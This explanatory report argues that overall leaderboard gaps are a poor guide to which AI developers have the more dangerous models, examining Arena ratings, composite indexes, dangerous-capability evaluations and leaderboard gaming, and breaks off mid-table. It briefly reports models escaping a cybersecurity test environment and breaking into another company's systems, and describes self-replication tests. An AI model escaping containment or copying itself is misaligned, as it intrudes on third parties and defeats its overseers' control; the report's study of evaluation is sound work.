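# Why overall AI leaderboard gaps mislead about which developers have the more dangerous models

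## What the rankings claim and what counts as a dangerous capability

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by performance. Some leaderboards use votes from ordinary users, and others average test scores. Each model gets a number, so readers can see the gap between any two models. Journalists, investors and officials often apply that gap to the companies and countries behind the models. Some also use it to judge who has the systems that could do the most harm, although nobody designed the leaderboards for that purpose.

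In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came third on the Artificial Analysis index (2026) and beat a recent flagship model from the American company Anthropic in a ranking by user votes. But in a British and American government test, it took none of 41 software exploits as far as hijacking the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

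The day after the model's release, Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), cited the user-vote rankings as evidence that the American lead was gone. Until then, Axios reported, American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that put China six to twelve months behind. Both the comfort and the later alarm came from reading the gap between the two countries. Axios was writing mostly about prices and markets, where an overall ranking is a fair guide, but the same ranking can mislead when it is used to judge whose models are more dangerous.

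### Three kinds of measurement

A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. The main one is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began as a PhD research project at UC Berkeley. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, votes for the better of two answers and only then learns which models wrote them. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Arena reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users. Those users ask about whatever they are working on, mostly writing, coding, design and search. Few of them could judge whether an answer about virus culture or browser exploits is correct.

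A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) into a single score. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, the model works through simulated business projects lasting several weeks, using spreadsheets and chat logs as source files. Another has 3,000 factual questions and deducts marks for invented answers. Artificial Analysis describes none of the nine as a test of cyberattack or biological risk, though some of the coding skills would be useful to a hacker. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers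 and the difficulty of the questions together, so the index can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to directly measure an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm. Many impressive skills pose no such threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Evaluation methods include question sets, simulated networks and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone.

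Dangerous-capability evaluations are slow, and evaluators withhold a lot of information. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of British government testing, withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and does not name companies alongside its results. Leaderboards are public, updated often, and cover nearly every model on the market, which probably explains much of why people use them as a stand-in for these evaluations.

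### The three domains

Three kinds of ability recur in these evaluations: cyberattack, biology and autonomous operation.

The worry with cyberattack is that a model could find weaknesses in software and break into systems, or help a person do so. A typical test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

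In biology, the concern is that a model could help someone make or spread a pathogen. UK AISI has models write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and scores them from 1 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component, so the experiment would fail. Laboratory staff have carried out some of the protocols to check whether the scores are accurate.

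Autonomous operation covers what a model can do without a person directing it, especially where that would make it hard to control. In a simplified self-replication test, the model tries to spread copies of itself across computers. Success rates on UK AISI's tests of this kind rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though UK AISI found no model that tried to replicate itself unprompted.

Governments care about these abilities because of national security. Under the mandate NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American testing centre is to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and also to assess the state of international competition. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US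 finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Developers have their own reasons to track dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The large American developers also have safety policies that depend on catching early signs of a dangerous capability in time to put protections in place.

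### Who does the measuring

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). That change followed a government-wide federal decision to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The center's assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carry the earlier name, CAISI. It also tests models before release under agreements with companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

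Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 leading systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. SecureBio is a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics and builds tests of practical virology knowledge. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. Artificial Analysis and Arena are companies that mainly assess how useful models are to the people who choose between them.

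### What a gap is a gap in

A model is a single trained system. A developer is the organisation that trains it, and may have several models at once, some on sale, some restricted and some unfinished. The gap between two developers therefore depends on which models are counted. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points but was unavailable to customers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 55. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points with Fable 5 included, or by one point without it.

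People state gaps in three units. Points are the simplest, and they mean nothing outside their own scale.

CAISI plots cyber ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task once in a hundred tries, the stronger model solves it only about 9% of the time. The practical difference between two models therefore depends on how hard the task is, even when the gap in their scores is the same.

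Gaps between models are most often given in months, which is also the easiest unit to misread. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. This is a backward-looking lag, meaning that the American systems were at DeepSeek's current level about eight months earlier. The forward-looking lag, the time DeepSeek will need to reach the leaders' present level, may be longer or shorter. The lag also depends on the test. For models released up to late 2025, UK AISI estimated that freely downloadable models trailed closed ones by four months on the Artificial Analysis index and by up to eight on METR's time-horizon tasks.

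### The argument from rank to danger

Hardly anyone writes the inference out in full. It needs four premises:

1. The ranking reflects general ability.
2. Near the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the day, general ability fixes dangerous ability.
3. A developer's released and ranked model stands for the developer.
4. Capability stands for danger.

The conclusion that a small gap in rank means a small gap in danger depends on all four premises. They are plausible, since stronger models tend to be stronger at most things and companies have strong commercial reasons to release good work. But each can fail in a way that makes a developer look more or less dangerous than it is.

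If the ranking partly reflects something other than general ability, such as a pleasant style or long practice on well-known tests, a developer that works hard on those things will look closer to the leader than it is, and one that neglects them will look further behind. UK AISI suspects a similar effect in its two estimates, since developers outside the lead may tune their models more heavily for mainstream benchmarks. Its other hypothesis is that open models have more trouble with long tasks, which would be a real weakness that the index does not measure.

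General ability might be measured perfectly and still leave dangerous ability open. <br>

Two models with equal overall scores can differ in hacking ability because only one developer trained for it. CSIS argues that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they improve, because training favours skills that a computer can check easily, and code is easier to check than laboratory work. If so, a developer can match its rivals overall but be well behind or ahead of them in one dangerous domain. The best models of 2026 are clearly better hackers than the chatbots of 2023, but the dispute is over the few models near the frontier, whose overall scores are close together.

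A developer's place in the rankings depends on which models it chooses to release. Arena lists only models that are generally available, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, although developers can test unreleased ones there under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. A leading company that withholds its strongest model looks closer to its rivals than it is. Two companies with equally strong unreleased models can look far apart because one releases its model sooner.

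Capability is only one part of danger. CSIS compares the route to a harmful outcome to a ladder. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and a model may add a few more. The same model can therefore matter little to a novice and a great deal to a state programme that lacks one piece of knowledge. In UK AISI's work, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which CSIS also cites, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but being able to write a protocol does not mean being able to carry it out.

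A model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that developers use against misuse. A weaker model that anyone can download and alter may add more risk in practice than a stronger one with good safeguards. In that case, the ranking places the more dangerous model lower, perhaps in second or tenth place.

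The argument from overall rank to danger rests on a false premise, so it doesn't justify its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true because errors can cancel. For example, a developer's models may be worse at hacking than their rank suggests but also have weaker safeguards, and so be about as dangerous as the rank implied.

### What a failed test leaves open

Direct tests avoid some of these problems, but a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do at least that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that a pass sets a lower bound on ability, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

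A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget that testers spend to get its best performance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in one common class on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

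The same problem affects gaps between scores. If one model scores 30% and another 50%, both figures are minimums, and the gap between the models' full capabilities may be larger or smaller than 20 points. Testers who know one developer's models better, or can spend more on them, may create a gap or hide one. UK AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, since it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further) and does not use the maximum computing power on each attempt. It also found that the advantage of elaborate tooling on a software engineering benchmark peaked in late 2024, at almost 40% in average success rate, and has since shown signs of shrinking. Jumps as large as the one with Naptime may have become rarer, although UK AISI could not tell whether the benchmark was just running out of hard questions.

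Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failed test is never strong evidence of inability on its own. That seems too strict for misuse by people, and they partly concede this by saying that evaluators then need only be better than the likely attackers at getting results out of a model. If a determined government team fails, that is some evidence about what an amateur could do, but much weaker evidence about what a hostile state could do. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators once the model's weights are public.

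## What a rating built from human votes measures

Inferring a model's danger from its rank assumes that the rank reflects general ability. That assumption is weakest for preference leaderboards, which record only which of two answers a person liked better. Arena is a leaderboard of this kind, and much of the talk about China catching up with the United States in AI is based on its ratings.

### From votes to ratings

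Arena calls each contest between two anonymous answers a "battle", and a visitor who can't choose may declare a tie. Only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the ratings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair to any model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a single strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers it is

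P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, P is 50%. A 100-point lead raises it to 64%, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as it does on CAISI's cyber scale.

Arena chooses the ratings that make the votes people cast as likely as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If model A wins 60 of its 100 battles with model B, A rates about 70 points higher. If B beats model C by the same margin, A rates about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of battles with C, even if voters have never compared the two.

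Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose strength changes, but a released model mostly stays the same. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced a switch to Bradley–Terry ratings, which don't depend on the order of the votes.

A single rating rests on the strong assumption that each model has one overall strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from sport. Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but these results give no evidence of how well Tom plays tennis. Similarly, a rating built from chat votes predicts more chat votes on similar prompts, and anything beyond that needs separate evidence.

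On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, which it describes as a ranking for "everyday chat". Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,504. This 23-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini to Claude about 53% of the time. The model in fifteenth place was only 34 points behind Gemini, so voters would prefer it to Gemini about 45% of the time.

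Some of the order is hard to explain if the rating measures ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, had 1,503 points, one more than Claude Fable 5.2, which joined more than eight months later. Either Anthropic made almost no progress in between, or its progress no longer shows in everyday chat. OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen, although GPT-6 Astra had joined in September and the company's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July.

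### Why a percentage gap means nothing

A widely reported Arena gap comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. In March 2026, the highest-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI gave the 39-point difference as 2.7% and wrote that the gap between the countries had "effectively closed".

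The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. That would make sense if a score of zero meant no ability, as zero kilograms means no weight, but Arena's scale has no such zero. Arena multiplies the raw strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that the results look like chess ratings, and it calls this step "purely cosmetic". Adding a different constant would change the percentage and leave every prediction as it was:

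| Constant added | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Gap as a percentage | Share of votes for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 1,000 (Arena's choice) | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |

Even on Arena's own scale, a percentage lead depends on which of the two scores is the denominator. Stanford HAI gives the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, though both figures come from the same 49-point lead.

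The error gets worse when people compare these percentages with other kinds. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. The 2.7% is a fraction of an Arena rating, while the 2023 figures are differences between benchmark scores, so the two can't be meaningfully compared.

A fair comparison is between current and earlier Arena win rates. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With that gap, voters would choose GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. The American lead had narrowed to 5 points by February 2025, or 51% of votes, and then widened to 39 points by March 2026, or 56%.

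All of this describes how often visitors preferred American answers. Stanford HAI calls capability "no longer a clear differentiator" between top models, but votes on everyday chat can't establish that. It is more careful elsewhere in the same chapter, where it warns that preferences may not match correctness and recommends Arena as a complement to other measures.

### What people ask and what they can check

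Anyone can vote on Arena, which describes its voters as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Singh and colleagues think the voters lean towards developers, who may ask a disproportionate number of puzzles and mathematics questions. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions mentioning *Star Trek* but none mentioning Chaucer. LMSYS sorted 50,000 early prompts into topics that included role-play, story writing and programming advice.

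Prompts have become harder since then, but hard ones are still a minority. In November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 5.5% of prompts qualified as expert-level, which Arena judges by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need.

Because expert prompts are such a small share of the total, the overall rating can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose a model wins 90% of battles on expert prompts and exactly half of the rest. It would lead by about 380 points on expert prompts alone, but over all prompts it would win 52% of battles and lead by about 15 points. Real models don't divide so neatly, but when both answers to an easy question are good, voters choose almost at random, which narrows the gap between ratings. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305 points in November 2026. By the rating formula, it would still win about 22% of its battles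 against Gemini 4 Carbon, presumably because many everyday requests don't need a better model. Arena now publishes a separate expert leaderboard and says that expert prompts distinguish models more sharply.

Even the expert prompts seldom call for dangerous capabilities, because battles are poorly suited to testing them. A voter comparing two exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw, would need a vulnerable machine to find out which one works. A biologist with a failed cell culture might wait days to learn which model had diagnosed the problem correctly. A task that takes a model a day doesn't fit into a pair of chat replies. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate agent leaderboard for longer work with tools, which uses signals such as file downloads and retries. People with criminal plans also have good reason to avoid Arena, since it publishes some users'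 conversations as research data, with identifying details removed.

Voters can easily see whether an answer follows their instructions, suits their purpose and reads well, and with a little effort they can run a short program. They find it much harder to check facts outside their own field. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A laboratory protocol with a missing step could likewise win a vote if it were clear and well organised.

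When a prompt touches on a dangerous subject, votes may also favour the less capable model because the more capable one refuses to answer. Most voters will probably prefer an attempt to a refusal, so a model that could write a working exploit, but whose developer has trained it to refuse, may lose to a weaker model that writes a broken one. The effect on overall ratings is probably small, because such prompts are rare.

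### Correcting for style

Voters respond to presentation as well as content, and Arena corrects for some of this. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. They changed the Bradley–Terry calculation to account for how much the two answers in each battle differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation credits part of those wins to length and only the rest to the model. This correction, called style control, changed the ranking.

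Stanford HAI used ratings with style control, so the 39-point gap between the United States and China remained after that correction. But style control adjusts only for the features that Arena counts, not for confident answers that are wrong or for the mix of prompts.

Tone also affects votes. Arena has developed a similar correction for positive sentiment and emoji, but warns that positive tone may correlate with better answers, in which case the correction would also remove some real quality. Developers can also target voters' preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* describes how models can climb preference rankings by exploiting a taste for lists, bold text and emoji, and finds that less than 1% biased data in a training set is enough to create a strong preference for a format.

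### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Arena, but Meta released a different model to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the public version to the leaderboard. According to Stanford HAI, Meta disputed criticism that it had used special variants to improve its rankings.

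In November 2026 the public version ranked 260th on Arena. Its age only partly explains its rank, since models from OpenAI and DeepSeek dated March 2025 ranked 101st and 177th.

Later that April, Singh and colleagues published a much broader critique. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They used records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected random battles and used them to identify models that developers were testing under anonymous labels. Meta had 27 of these private variants on the main leaderboard in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10.

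Private testing can inflate a rating because a developer can try many variants and release the one with the best score. Suppose Meta's 27 variants were all equally good, and that Arena measured each rating with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 points, which would take about 1,200 votes. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings would be two standard errors, or about 20 points, too high by chance alone. This is nearly the whole gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.

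Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena did not show all models equally often. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A developer that hosts its own model sees the prompts from its battles, so more appearances give it more data. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

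To measure the effect of such data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model of similar size, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slipped slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most. This is direct evidence that a developer can raise its standing with voters without making its model more capable in general.

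### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, objected to much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that ArenaHard is judged by another AI model, not human voters, so the doubled win rate was not a result on Arena itself. That is a reasonable limit on the finding, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's. LMArena also argued, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within ordinary statistical error of each other. But a developer that tests many variants and keeps the best benefits from that error.

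The sharpest dispute was over the size of that benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the simulation assumed how widely the variants' scores would spread, and that this assumption produced the result. LMArena put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

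Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only cause. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is a little over 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, a developer would need variants whose scores spread about ten times as widely as chance alone would produce, so most of the differences between them would have to be real.

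LMArena added that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in after release. If a model's first 2,000 votes happen to overstate its rating by 20 points, and it then collects 18,000 ordinary ones, the error falls to about 2 points. Real differences between variants remain, and LMArena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model. But "best" means the variant that voters like most. If a developer picks the friendliest of 27 variants, its rating will stay high because people do like it, but that rating will still be a poor guide to whether the model can break into a network.

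LMArena denied having a secret policy, saying that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) described anonymous testing and private results. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording had been unclear. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found LMArena's first replies disappointing because they left out the issue of developers choosing their best variant. Willison wanted each top score to be published with the number of variants the developer had tried and the scores of the others.

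Arena has since changed several rules, according to its changelog. In July 2025 it began reweighting battles so that models which appear often don't have disproportionate influence. In September 2025 it began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, and filtering out people with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected two biases in votes from a new kind of battle that begins in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

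Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that offers early access to a model on Arena to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model if it differs. This addresses the problem with Llama 4, but developers may still test several variants in private, and the policy doesn't require them to publish the scores of the ones they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked for all scores to be published and for a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time.

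### What the votes measure well

Arena's votes are good evidence of which chatbot people prefer for their own everyday purposes. Voters don't know which company's model wrote each answer, so a famous name gives no advantage. They also bring their own questions, which makes the answers harder to memorise than those of a fixed test. Memorising is still possible, because some questions recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. Votes also reflect qualities that are hard to define in a marking scheme, such as whether an explanation is pitched at the right level. A business choosing a model to talk to its customers may find Arena's rating more useful than a mathematics score.

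Large rating gaps also reflect real differences in ability. The bottom of Arena's list in November 2026 consisted mostly of small open models from 2023, and the models at the top are clearly better at nearly everything, including hacking. In 2023, when GPT-4 was 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model, the votes were a reasonable guide to which country had the more capable systems. Today's leading models are 20 or 40 points apart, and differences in style, prompts or private testing could account for much of a gap that size.

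## Composite indexes and the "months behind" figure

Composite indexes avoid most of the problems with votes. Most of their tests have answers that a program or a marking scheme can check, so a confident tone or a tidy list does little to raise a model's score. But someone has to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts. When models are closely matched, those choices can affect their ranking more than the differences between them do.

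*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that Moonshot's new model had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Kimi's two-point lead became an 11-point deficit because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests it used to score the same two models.

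### A weighted average

The Artificial Analysis index is the easiest of the main composites to calculate. Each test produces a score from 0 to 100, and the index multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. These are the weights in the current version:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works through simulated business projects | 15% |
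| | AutomationBench-AA | Completes office tasks across several simulated apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical jobs at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows at a command line | 15% |
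| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, or admits that it doesn't know | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 10% |

Converting test scores to a common scale also involves a choice. AA-Briefcase produces chess-style ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. An extra 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. A different divisor would change how much the test affects the index.

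The arithmetic also shows how Kimi K3.1 Pro fell so far. On Terminal-Bench-Science, new in version 5, it scored 34% to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5's 59%. At a weight of 15%, that test alone puts 3.75 points between them, more than the 3-point gap between their overall scores on the previous version. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. Six different models led at least one of the nine tests, so different weights could have produced a different leader.

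Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the leading models scored so high that the test no longer separated them. It has also moved towards private tests, which developers can't train their models on, and these now make up 60% of the index. The new version may well be a better measure than the old one. If so, the three-point gap that readers saw in October was partly a result of old or familiar tests.

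Effort settings can produce differences just as large. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analyst who writes as scaling01 objects to fixed weights in general, complaining that the index uses hand-picked weights and ignores how difficult each test is. In the July 2026 version of the index, short coding problems and tasks for AI agents made up 58% of the total. scaling01 still thinks the index ranks models well for everyday usefulness, which is what most of Artificial Analysis's customers want to know.

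### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the hand-picked weights with a statistical model. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

score = σ(s × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model 5 points above the difficulty should score 62% if the slope is 0.1 and 92% if it is 0.5. A steep benchmark separates similar models better than a shallow one, but it saturates sooner and so is useful over a narrower range.

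Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the models' scores. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. As on Arena, percentage differences between these scores are meaningless. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

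Because the index fits all its scores together, adding a benchmark can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, uses a simpler form of IRT with one parameter for each question, its difficulty δ. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

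p = σ(θ − δ)

The formula has no slope parameter, so every question is assumed to separate models equally well. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. If two models attempt the same question, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels out the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in their abilities. A given ability gap therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

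CAISI chooses some weights. It divides its tests into five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gives equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

Both methods summarize a model's ability as a single number. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, the fit gives it an ability in between, which predicts too much success at hacking and too little at mathematics. How often real models are that uneven depends on how strongly different skills correlate across models.

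### How much of an index concerns dangerous abilities

Very little of the Artificial Analysis index tests cyberattack or biology directly. Security is one of five topics Artificial Analysis lists for Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it makes up 2% of the index if the topics are equal in size. In Terminal-Bench-Science, 19 of the 70 tasks are in the life sciences, and these account for about 4% of the index. They test whether a model can do a biologist's computing, and a model could be good at that without knowing how to keep a virus alive in a laboratory.

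The index covers autonomous operation much better. Five of the nine tests, which together carry 60% of the weight, require the model to work through long tasks with tools and without human help. A model would need the same skills to operate on its own for any purpose. But none of the five involves the model copying itself to another machine or hiding from the people in charge.

Cyber makes up a fifth of CAISI's composite, which has no domain for biological weapons. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index that includes many cyber benchmarks missing from its general index. Using the cyber index, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models had a longer lag than Epoch AI usually estimates for overall capability.

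The best count of how common benchmarks cover these subjects is in *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the abilities listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An AI model sorted the questions, after the researchers had checked its judgement against human experts on a sample of 597.

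| Ability in the code of practice | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

The 53 relevant questions are about one in every 3,700. That ratio exaggerates the problem a little, since nearly a third of the questions come from a single test of social bias, which nobody would expect to cover hacking. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and the new indexes rely much more on long practical tasks than these six benchmarks did. One of the six, Humanity's Last Exam, is still used in a revised form called HLE-Diamond. Of the original 2,500 questions, two were about offensive cyber and none were about chemical or biological threats.

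An index with a low count can still be of some use as a guide to danger, because models that do poorly on ordinary tasks probably do poorly on harmful ones too. But any information about danger in the overall score has to come indirectly, through this correlation between ordinary and harmful skills.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results made it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's results against GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, show where most of the difference came from:

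| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
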